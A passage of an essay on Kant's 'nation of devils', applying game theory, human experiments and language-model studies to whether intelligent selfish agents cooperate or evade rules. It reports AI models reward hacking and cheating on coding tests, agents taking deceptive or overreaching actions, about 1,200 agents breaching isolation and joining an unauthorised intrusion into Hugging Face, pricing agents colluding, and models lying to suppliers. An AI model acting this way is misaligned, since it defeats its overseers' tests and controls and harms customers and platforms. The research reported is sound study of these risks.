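Greater intelligence would make devils better judges of character and also better liars, and Gauthier's argument doesn't show which would matter more. Derek Parfit raised another objection, that a disposition can be worth having even though some of the acts it leads to are irrational. A devil who has won his partner's trust gains nothing more from being trustworthy in that transaction, so he will cheat if he still can, and he therefore needs some way to make himself unable to cheat.

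### Programs that can read each other

Software might give intelligent devils a way to cooperate. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considers players who each submit a program to play for them, where each program can read the other's code. A devil could submit a program that keeps a rule if the other program is identical and breaks it otherwise.

If both devils submit this program, each gets 48. A devil who submits anything else will face a program that breaks the rule, so he gets 25 at best. Neither can gain by switching, even though they meet only once and there is no court.

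Comparing texts is a crude test, since one extra space would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Both versions need someone to guarantee that the program a devil shows is the one he runs. Today's AI systems also can't read one another in this way, because nobody can reliably work out from a large neural network's parameters what it will do.

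### How likely must another meeting be?

Devils who can't read each other's minds can still cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same two devils play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose also that each keeps the rule until the other breaks it, then breaks it in every later round.

A devil who breaks the rule gains 2 now, because he gets 50 instead of 48. In every later round he gets 25 instead of 48, a loss of 23. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so he does at least as well by keeping the rule when

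**23 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/25 = 0.08**

An 8 per cent chance of another meeting is enough to sustain cooperation, even without police or good will. The threshold is this low because cheating brings little gain. If a cheat got 70 instead of 50, the threshold would be about 49 per cent.

Above the threshold, cooperation can last once it starts, but it may never start. If each devil expects the other to break the rule in every round, each does best to break it too. A devil who tries cooperating with such a partner gets 12 in the first round instead of 25. He should take that risk only if he is confident enough that his partner will cooperate until someone cheats, and how confident he must be depends on the continuation probability.

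| Chance of another round | Confidence he needs in his partner |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96% |
| 25% | 70% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 75% | 16% |

At 8 per cent he would need to be certain.

Cooperation also fails if the devils know which round is last, because the backward reasoning that applied to Fehr and Gächter's game leads them to cheat in every round. A single mistake can end cooperation between partners who never forgive. And most members of a nation are strangers who will never meet twice, so they need some way to learn how others have behaved.

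### Cleverer people, longer games

The devils' payoffs come from an experiment in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), which tested whether more intelligent people cooperate more. Students at the University of Warwick took a test made up of visual patterns with a piece missing. Two days later, the experimenters divided them into groups with higher and lower scores, without telling them why, and had them play for 45 minutes. Each student played one partner until chance ended the match, then moved on to another in the same group.

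When each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another, the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The rate then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring ones.

The abler students don't seem to have been nicer. They cooperated no more than the others in their first round, were if anything quicker to punish cheating, and afterwards were no more likely to say that they had cooperated because it was right or made them feel good. But they were more consistent, while students in the lower-scoring groups more often cheated straight after a round in which both partners had cooperated. This gained them 2 points but put the rest of the match at risk. These lapses were fairly rare at first, but each one led a partner to expect less cooperation, and the effect built up.

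By the end of the session, a conditional cooperator in the lower-scoring groups could expect to earn 28 per cent more than someone who always cheated. Even so, Proto and colleagues estimate that 44 per cent of the students in those groups were always cheating, against their own interest. When the experimenters mixed students of all scores, both higher-scoring and lower-scoring students cooperated more, perhaps because the higher-scoring ones taught their partners that cheating had consequences.

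The experimenters sorted other students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 per cent more in the first round, but the difference became small over time. More conscientious students cooperated less, which the researchers attribute to their caution. These results are encouraging for Kant's claim, because intelligence increased cooperation more than agreeableness did over many rounds.

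But when the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, apart from one higher-scoring session in which it rose. That chance was still far above the 8 per cent needed to sustain cooperation. The abler students probably failed to cooperate because a player now needed 38 per cent confidence in a partner instead of 16. So intelligence helped people to collect a large and fairly safe gain from cooperation, but not every gain that was possible in theory. The students also all came from one university, so the experiment compares fairly able people with very able ones and doesn't show what would happen among far more intelligent beings.

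### Knowing that your partner is less clever

The Warwick students knew nothing about their partners' scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2021), 100 people in Germany played the same game, with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. In half of the sessions, each player saw his own test score and a narrow range containing his partner's.

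This information reduced cooperation. By the tenth match, players who had it were about 15 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round with a new partner. Over the whole session, their odds of cooperating at the start of a match were about 70 per cent lower, after adjusting for other differences between players. Cooperation fell most when the two scores were far apart.

The abler partners caused the drop in cooperation. When they could see that they had the higher intelligence score, their odds of opening with cooperation fell by more than 75 per cent, while their less able partners did not significantly change their behaviour. The less able partners therefore more often received 12, the payoff for cooperating with someone who cheats. The abler players earned no more than they would have without the information, and later in the session they went back to cooperating.

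The 2021 paper leaves open whether the abler players were protecting themselves from partners they expected to cheat or trying to exploit partners they expected to cooperate. The published version, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), attributes their behavior to lower trust. In either case, the abler players misjudged the situation, because cooperating had the higher expected payoff if at least one partner in five would reciprocate, and their partners were no less cooperative than before.

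Lambrecht and colleagues also tried a game in which two players get nothing unless they settle on one of two outcomes, each better for one of them. Abler players who knew the intelligence scores held out more often for their preferred outcome when the worse-off player would get 25 against the other's 48, but gave way more often when the worse-off player would get only 12. The researchers suspect that the pairs needed some rule for deciding who should get more, and favoured the less able player because the stakes were so unequal. A selfish player might accept such a rule to avoid getting nothing, even if it favoured the other player.

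### Do language models follow incentives?

Researchers can also test this with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They can tell the models to be selfish, then compare those that reason at length before answering with those that don't.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested three reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Each played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. The models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with partners that rewarded cooperation and usually forgave cheating, but 18 per cent with partners that exploited them.

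The researchers also used a game in which a player does better by cooperating, whatever the partner does, so even a devil would cooperate. The reasoning models cooperated every time. Three older models, which answered without reasoning first, cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they were trying to match a partner who had cheated. But the reasoning models also differ from the older ones in training and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

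In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of intelligence, and they also test whether strangers cooperate. In each round of their main game, one agent could give up 1 point so that another agent received 5. The giver became a receiver in the next round, but no two agents met twice. In some versions, the receiver could post a public message about what the giver had done. The researchers told the agents to care only about their own long-term payoffs, like Kant's devils.

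They also told the agents how much to value the future. With a discount factor of 0.1, a point in the next round is worth a tenth of a point now. An agent who refuses to give saves 1 point but may lose a gift of 5 in the next round if others hear about it. Giving can therefore be worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 0.2. It can't be worthwhile if there is no gossip or if the agents know which round is last.

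One of the models, DeepSeek-V3.1, can run with its reasoning switched on or off. The table shows how often four kinds of agent gave.

| Situation | Can giving pay? | DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | o4-mini (reasoning) | GPT-4o mini (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gossip | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Gossip, known last round | No | 0% | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| Gossip, discount factor 0.1 | No | 0% | 27% | 1% | 100% |
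| Gossip, discount factor 0.99 | Yes | 100% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

GPT-4o mini gave almost regardless of the incentives once there was gossip. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the incentives fairly well without reasoning and perfectly with reasoning. This is the best evidence that intelligence makes conduct follow incentives more closely, whether they favour cooperation or not. It also shows selfish agents cooperating with strangers for the reason Hobbes gave the Foole, that they would lose the help of others if they got a bad name.

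The evidence isn't uniform. Kimi-K2, which Zhu and colleagues also class as a reasoning model, gave 52 per cent of the time when giving couldn't benefit it. Qwen3-235B gave only 69 per cent of the time when giving could benefit it. Some prompts also explained how to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, but removing this explanation mainly affected weaker models.

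People readily adjust to incentives in this way. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 per cent when their partners kept changing. Most of the language models in the comparison barely adjusted or adjusted in the opposite direction. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, who had less opportunity to reciprocate.

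Foresight may matter more than general cleverness. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) analyses agents that learn from one another's past moves. An agent that predicts only its partner's next move and chooses the best response for that round will end up cheating in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that also predicts how its partner will respond later can sustain cooperation, and simulations with a small open model supported this. But Kang's proof guarantees only that such agents will come close to some equilibrium. Permanent mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, so foresight does not guarantee cooperation.

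Seeing more of the past doesn't always help agents cooperate either. In a public goods game from *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated fully when it saw no history and about 70 per cent of the time when it saw the last 80 rounds. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully in both cases.

### Were the early reasoning models shrewd?

An earlier study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show that reasoning makes models selfish. It adapted the game in which Gürerk and colleagues had let people choose between communities with and without sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, a copy could contribute up to 20 tokens to its community's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason before answering, contributed 18.7 tokens on average. The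 reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and usually avoided the community with sanctions.

o1-mini earned 39.8 tokens a round, about the 40 that everyone gets when nobody contributes. GPT-4o earned 48.1, and full cooperation would have brought 52.

Free-riding may have been a sensible choice for each copy of o1-mini, because the other copies were free-riding too, even though all of them missed the larger gain from building a community in which contributing was worthwhile. In a community of seven, a contributor gets back only about 0.23 of each token, so contributing when the others don't is a loss. A single free-rider among six copies of GPT-4o, which hardly ever punished anyone, would have earned about 59. The experimenters also gave the models no goal, so we can't be sure that o1-mini was trying to earn as much as it could.

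More reasoning led o3-mini, another reasoning model, to contribute more but earn less. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran it at three levels of reasoning effort. As effort increased, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, but its earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0, which is less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. It also relied more on punishment at higher effort, and punishment reduced the earnings of both the punisher and the punished.

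### What incentives leave open

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that they were similar in strategic skill but cooperated at very different rates, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size or ability to reason. The comparison is rough because the strongest models faced only scripted opponents and played each pairing once, while the smaller models also played one another.

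The models differed most in the last round of the prisoner's dilemmas, which the players knew would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth, when nobody could reward it for doing so. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, even at the start.

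GPT-5 Nano's play matched the textbook strategy for a game with a known last round, but the argument for that strategy assumes that the other player reasons the same way. In one version of the game, mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, mutual cheating earned each 1, and cheating a cooperator earned the cheater 5. Against a partner who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, cheating in all ten rounds earns 14 points, cooperating in all ten earns 30, and cheating only in the tenth earns 32. An intelligent devil would try to find out what kind of partner he had, and against this one he would play much as Gemini 3 Pro did.

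Whether a model cooperates can depend on which model it is, how its partner behaves, and what it has been told about the partner and the end of the game. When de Melo and colleagues told Gemini 3 that its partner had a cooperative reputation and the partner then behaved generously, it cooperated in the last round too. In the same situation, GPT-5.2 always cheated and Claude 4.6 always cooperated. The models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) kept cooperation at 89 to 95 per cent through round 15, but nobody had told them which round would be the last, so cooperating may have been the selfish choice.

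Intelligence helps an agent work out how to achieve its goals, but it doesn't determine what those goals are. Claude's cooperation in the last round seems to come from training rather than calculation, and an equally capable model with different training could cheat. Its partners might not find out until the last round, because a selfish agent with enough foresight has good reason to behave like an honest one until then.

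Sometimes an agent has no incentive either to help others or to refuse. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the others. Sharing information cost nothing, and they told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. The reasoning model o3 achieved 17 per cent of what perfect cooperation would have produced, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. Across eight models, general capability did not predict success.

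The trouble with o3 was mostly that it was unwilling to share information. It reached 95 per cent of the maximum when software automatically answered every request for information, but 15 per cent when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. A purely selfish agent would have had no reason to refuse, since refusing gained it nothing, but some of the models seem to have treated the others as competitors. Yadav and colleagues found that a small bonus for sharing truthfully got the uncooperative models to help. A constitution for such agents would have to reward helping even when the helper loses nothing by it.

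## Does intelligence help self-interested agents to get around rules?

A devil who understands incentives will see that, besides keeping a rule or openly breaking it, he can try to escape it while everyone else stays bound, which is what all of Kant's devils want. There are at least five ways to do this, and each calls for a somewhat different ability.

Suppose a state forbids merchants to add water to wine, and one merchant would like to sell diluted wine anyway.

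| Route | What the merchant does | Ability he mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Using a gap in the wording | Adds weak cider, which no law forbids | Imagining cases that the lawmakers missed |
| Hiding a breach | Waters only the barrels that inspectors rarely taste | Predicting how other people search |
| Winning over the enforcers | Talks or pays the inspector into passing his wine | Knowing what the inspector wants |
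| Colluding with rivals | Agrees with the other merchants that nobody will report anybody | Judging whom to trust and holding a pact together |
| Changing the rules | Gets the legislature to define wine as a drink that may contain water | Planning far ahead and building a coalition |

The merchant who adds cider commits no offence, and neither does the one who lawfully gets the definition changed. They face no penalty to weigh against the gain, and they can even advertise.

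### Why rules have gaps

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield explain the problem through the economics of contracts. They describe a complete contract as one that would specify what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would leave a devil nothing to exploit, but economists and lawyers have recognised for decades that people usually can't write one. For example, if a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, it may be unclear whether he still owes them after a hurricane destroys the crop, or whether the buyer must pay if the peas are rotten.

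Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the case, and others because covering it would have cost too much. A third kind is harder to remove because the parties may know exactly what matters but have no way to prove it to a court, so writing it down would be pointless.

The number of possible cases also grows very fast with the number of relevant circumstances. If twenty yes-or-no circumstances could affect whether an act is acceptable, they can combine in more than a million ways, and thirty can combine in more than a billion. Lawmakers can cover all of these cases with a short general rule, such as "deal fairly", but then a judge has to decide what fairness requires each time, and a devil can try to win the judge over. If lawmakers write precise rules instead, he can exploit the wording.

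Most human contracts work despite their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room, and who finds a vase in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her reputation or feel guilty if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A devil would walk around the vase if he expected to pay for it, but would knock it over if nobody could find out who broke it.

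Gaps do the most damage when a state or an employer rewards what it can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair. The mechanics have a reason to tell customers that sound cars need repairing, since the garage can count repairs but can't easily check a diagnosis. For similar reasons, economists have argued that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by their pupils' test scores, which could lead them to neglect what the tests leave out. But this remedy works only if teachers will do some good work without a reward, and a devil on a fixed salary would do as little as the school allowed.

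### Beating a tax without breaking the law

Legal tax avoidance is probably the clearest case of skill helping people get around a rule. The United States taxes very large gifts at 40 per cent, and some rich parents avoid the tax with a grantor retained annuity trust. In simplified form, a mother puts shares worth $100 million into a trust, which must pay her back $100 million plus interest at a government-set rate, say 3 per cent. If the shares grow to $120 million in a year, she gets $103 million back and her children keep $17 million. She owes almost no gift tax, because on paper she gave almost nothing away, and the family saves $6.8 million. If the shares fall, she takes them back, and the arrangement has cost her only lawyers' fees.

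Congress set the rules for this kind of trust in 1990, while closing a different loophole. The journalist Zachary Mider reported in 2013 that Richard Covey, the lawyer who pioneered the technique, thought it might have cost the government more than $100 billion since 2000. The mother doesn't have to be clever herself, since she can hire somebody like Covey. A devil's ability to get around rules therefore also depends on what advice he can afford.

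Courts can sometimes close a gap by asking what a rule was for. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court ruled against a woman who had set up a company, used it to pass shares to herself at a lower rate of tax, and dissolved it within a week. She had followed the wording of the law on company reorganisations, but the court made her pay the higher tax because the company had no business purpose. This approach catches many schemes that a literal reading would allow. It also makes everyone depend more on the judges, and judges in a nation of devils would look for a law's purpose only when doing so benefited them.

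### Detection as a contest

In the earlier example, ten honest rivals deterred the devil because a 40 per cent chance of losing 500 outweighed a gain of 100. But that chance depends on how well he hides compared with how well they search.

Let E be the enforcers' ability to detect a breach and O the offender's ability to conceal it. A simple formula for the chance of detection, of a kind that economists often use for contests, is

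**p = E/(E + O)**

Nobody has measured these abilities on a common scale, so the numbers below are only illustrative. They start from E = 2 and O = 3, which gives the original 40 per cent.

| Change in ability | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does the devil obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 200 | Yes |
| Both sides become ten times as able | 40% | 200 | Yes |
| Only the offender doubles | 25% | 125 | Yes |
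| Only the offender triples | 18% | 91 | No |
| Only the offender becomes ten times as able | 6% | 31 | No |
| Only the enforcers triple | 67% | 333 | Yes |

Equal gains in the two abilities cancel out because the formula depends only on their ratio. A one-sided gain changes conduct little at first, because deterrence was stronger than necessary, but then eliminates deterrence completely.

A state could respond with heavier penalties, but these would stop working once offenders became able enough. The penalty would have to exceed 1,600 to deter an offender ten times as able as before, and 15,100 to deter one a hundred times as able, which is more than most devils have to lose.

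Equal gains in ability can still lead to more crime if they make crime more profitable. Suppose the state and the devils both become ten times as able, and the best crime open to a devil is now worth 300 instead of 100. The expected penalty is still 200, so he will commit it. The state would have to raise its penalties as intelligent devils become able to steal more.

### Are clever people more law-abiding, or just harder to catch?

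Researchers have long found that convicted offenders typically score about eight points lower on intelligence tests than other people. This may mean that intelligence helps people to keep rules, but it could also mean that clever offenders escape conviction.

Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested the second explanation in 1988 with adolescents from a New Zealand birth cohort. They compared delinquents known to the police with others who admitted to offences but had no police record. The two groups had similar scores, both lower than those of adolescents who were not delinquent, so differences in detection did not explain the gap. But in *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal* (2018), Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz found that American offenders with higher verbal scores were more likely to have avoided arrest. Intelligence may therefore help some offenders avoid arrest,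 even if this is not the main reason that convicted offenders have low scores.

None of this shows that intelligence itself makes people law-abiding, since people with high scores also tend to have better jobs and more to lose. Studies of this kind also mostly count offences that take little skill, such as theft and assault, and delinquency surveys don't cover more sophisticated ways around rules, such as using annuity trusts to reduce tax.

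Tax evasion is a better test of what skill can hide. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman matched leaked records of offshore accounts to tax records in Norway, Sweden and Denmark. They estimated that the richest 0.01 per cent of households evaded about 25 per cent of the taxes they owed, while random audits found less than 5 per cent at every level of wealth. The estimate depends on how typical the leaked accounts were, but it fits the contest formula well, because the same auditors who could catch ordinary taxpayers leaving wages off a return seldom found money that richer people had paid professionals to hide behind foreign companies.

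Changing a law can be even more profitable. In 2004, Congress let American multinationals bring foreign profits home for a limited time at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) calculated that the companies that had lobbied for this saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. They couldn't show that the lobbying caused the law. Companies that had spent nothing could use the same low rate, so every devil would rather leave the lobbying to others. Devils who were good at getting each other to share the work would be more dangerous to the state, although they would need the same skill to form a state at all.

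Persuasion is the ability for which there is some direct evidence about AI. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated online with either another person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. An inspector with a career to protect might be harder to persuade than a stranger in an online debate.

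### AI models and the flaws in their tests

Developers train and test AI models by scoring their work automatically, and scoring systems have gaps, as other sets of rules do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game. The model earned points by circling the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. They argue that such mistakes in specifying rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

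Researchers call this reward hacking. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering skill, defines it as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended work. It includes exploiting gaps in the wording and outright cheating, such as altering the scoring system or looking for hidden answers.

Recent coding models often get around rules when a problem is hard. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) reports that nearly every model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. The tests did not include the GPT or Qwen models. METR (June 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to have done so. METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

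A self-interested agent would follow much the same pattern, since cheating is most attractive when honest work will probably fail. But *Coding or Cheating?* suggests that the models got into the habit of looking for the answer during training, when it was available, and kept doing so in a test where it wasn't. If so, they were repeating what had worked before, whereas a devil who understood his new situation wouldn't waste time looking.

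The most capable AI models are often not the ones that cheat most, which suggests that intelligence alone doesn't lead to cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks and never used an exploit, while the weaker GPT-4o completed 79.5 per cent and exploited flaws in 0.9 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares this with 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek trained further with rewards to make R1-Zero. The comparison suggests that this training caused the difference, but one pair of models can't prove it, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring a general effect of model size from such rates.

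Strong models may also cheat less on a given test because they can pass it honestly. If so, their low cheating rates are weak evidence of how they would behave on tasks too hard for them. A model that avoids one kind of cheating may also still engage in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted flaws in 21 games and found that how often a model exploited one kind did not predict its behaviour with other kinds. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best combination of honest wins and little cheating.

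### Cooperation against the rules

The ability to cooperate doesn't always make agents easier to govern. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

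In this case, the agents cooperated successfully while seriously breaking the rules. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that they shared discoveries and divided up tasks, which let them achieve things that isolated agents probably couldn't have. They would score highly in experiments where cooperation counts as success. For a constitution, it matters who gains from the cooperation and who is harmed by it.

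Economists have studied the same problem in price-fixing, where customers need sellers to undercut one another, just as Kant's state needs rivals to expose one another. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) emphasises that the agents had not been told to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) sets out to replicate earlier work in which model-run firms divided markets between them without communicating.

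Sellers in a cartel keep prices high because the others will punish anyone who cuts them, so high prices alone don't prove that a cartel exists. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for such punishment by copying a simulated market partway through and forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price. If both firms had been charging 1.81 and one dropped to 1.63, a cartel partner should have retaliated. Of the nine untrained models they tested in this pricing game, only one retaliated. The others mostly followed fixed habits that happened to produce high prices, and most of the agents that wrote about starting a price war never started one.

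Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals. A model that faced a rival who copied its prices learned to keep them high but not to punish cheating. In some runs, a model that faced a rival who undercut it learned to match the cuts, which made large cuts unprofitable. When each model played a copy of itself, both pairs earned the same cartel profits, so a regulator who looked only at prices and profits could not have told them apart. The difference would matter to a new competitor who cut prices, because it would risk a price war only where someone was enforcing high prices.

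Existing competition law may not cover either case, because it targets agreements between people. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates some collusion only because nobody can prevent or prove it, not because it is harmless. Pricing agents that collude without an agreement would therefore also be using a gap in the law's wording.

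### Do the conspirators stay together?

Some models break agreements that they proposed themselves. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, put three of them in charge of competing vending machines in a simulation. A TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026) says that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink for less than $2.15. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle, so each would make at least 65 cents on every sale. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent a bottle for the chance to take their customers.

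Other experiments suggest ways to reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient agents raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 per cent and five by 3 per cent. Agents that worked in different ways also colluded less, and pairing a language model with a simpler learning program prevented lasting collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another and less under regulatory oversight. But they colluded sooner and more strongly when someone in authority pressed them for profit, and tended to put this demand ahead of avoiding the regulator.

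Bringing in newcomers has a more mixed record. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied five markets, each with two sellers run by the model GPT-6-Luna, and collusion developed in three of them. When both sellers stayed, they kept colluding in all 30 later periods observed. When the researchers replaced one seller with a fresh copy, collusion appeared in 9 of 30 periods, and when they replaced both, it appeared in only one. But the newcomers started with prices even higher than the cartel's, so customers were no better off. With so few markets, the result is preliminary, but it does show that ending a conspiracy doesn't automatically restore competition.

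A capable model can also make money without colluding. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, though it still lied to suppliers. When each model ran a business alone for a simulated year, Opus 5.5 made $9,235 on average and Opus 5 made $11,182. GPT-6 Astra made the most, $15,515, and never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which lied to suppliers, came second with $14,428.

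These models differed widely in their attitudes to rules, despite broadly similar skill, much as they had in the cooperation experiments. A selfish agent would do whatever paid best. For Astra that may have been honest trading, so its honesty in this test doesn't show what it would do if lying paid better.

### Can intelligent enforcers keep up?

Enforcers can use intelligence too, by looking for gaps in the rules before offenders find them. The AI company Poolside did this with its own tests. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), all four of the benchmarks it used for AI agents had flaws that let a model find the answers. Poolside closed the main leak, sent its corrections to the benchmarks' maintainers, and built an automatic judge to look for the remaining kinds of cheating. The judge and a manual review found no significant cheating in its results. This is encouraging,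 although Poolside was checking its own models and had designed the judge to catch kinds of cheating it already knew about.

A devil needs to find only one open gap in the law to get around it. Suppose the law contains 100 gaps, the state finds and closes each one with a probability of 95 per cent, and a devil would find each one with a probability of 10 per cent. If all these chances are independent, he will find an open gap about 39 per cent of the time. If he improves until he would find half of the gaps, his chance of success rises to 92 per cent. If the state also improves fivefold, missing one gap in a hundred instead of one in twenty, his chance returns to 39 per cent, because equal gains cancel out, as they do with detection.

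A state searching for gaps in its rules does better if its searchers think like the offenders. Sharing the offenders' blind spots does little harm, because a gap that neither side can see won't be used, though shared blind spots were a weakness when rivals were looking for breaches. If the state employed devils exactly as clever as the lawbreakers and let them search first, it would close every gap the lawbreakers could have found.

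The state could also pay devils to report gaps in its laws. Suppose that using a gap is worth 100 a year to a devil for five years, and that the state offers 150 to anyone who reports it. If he thinks he is the only one who knows, he will keep quiet and make 500. If he expects somebody else to report it within a year, he will take the 150 now. When more devils are intelligent enough to find the same gap, each can rely less on the others to keep quiet. Greater intelligence therefore helps the state here, unless the devils agree not to report the gap.

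General cleverness may not be enough for an enforcer, however, if it isn't good at the particular task. Developers often use one AI model, called a reward model, to score the answers of another. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models by pairing a good answer with one designed to win an undeserved score. They scored the good answer higher 68 to 84 per cent of the time, and some did worse than chance against particular tricks. The model with 20 billion parameters, a rough measure of size, did worse on most kinds of trick than models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

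Someone still has to close the gaps that enforcers find. American officials have understood annuity trusts for decades, and President Obama repeatedly asked Congress to restrict them, but Congress did not. The families who benefit know what they would lose, while the cost to any other taxpayer is too small to notice. A state of devils would have the same problem whenever the people who used a gap had more influence over the legislature than the people it harmed.

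## Does the argument survive when some agents are far stronger than others?

Kant's claim assumes the devils are vulnerable to one another. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even a small chance of another meeting could keep a devil honest, because his victim could retaliate. If the victim can't retaliate, the cheat gets 50 points in every round instead of 48, and he will keep cheating even if he is sure to meet the same neighbour every day.

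### Too weak to be feared

Hobbes thought that people are roughly equal by nature. In *Leviathan*, he wrote that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but never by enough to feel safe, so everyone has a reason to want peace.

He also considered what would follow if someone's power were irresistible. Hobbes saw no reason why such a man shouldn't have ruled everybody else as he pleased, without any agreement. (He was explaining God's right to rule over human beings.)

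Hobbes's argument does not require agents to be equal. A devil five times as strong as each of his neighbours still has to fear six of them acting together. The danger comes from an agent, or a group that can stay united, that is stronger than everyone who would oppose it combined.

In *Of Justice*, part of his 1751 work on the principles of morals, Hume argued that justice exists only because it is useful to society. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. Humanity would require us to treat them gently, he thought, but we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and their only protection would be our kindness, which they could not count on in a nation of devils.

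Hume thought that animals were plainly in this position. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority had tempted them to imagine that Native Americans were in it too, and to abandon justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He was more hopeful about women. Men together had the strength to keep women in slavery, and in many nations did, but he thought women could usually break up the men's alliance. Hume attributed this to women's charm, which is a poor explanation, but he was right that weaker people may be safer when the strong are divided.

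Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* points out that in the case of the weak creatures, Hume seems to assume that the conventions of justice won't cover those who had no part in making them. But the strong might find it useful to have a rule that protects everybody, including those who had no say in it.

### A country to retire in

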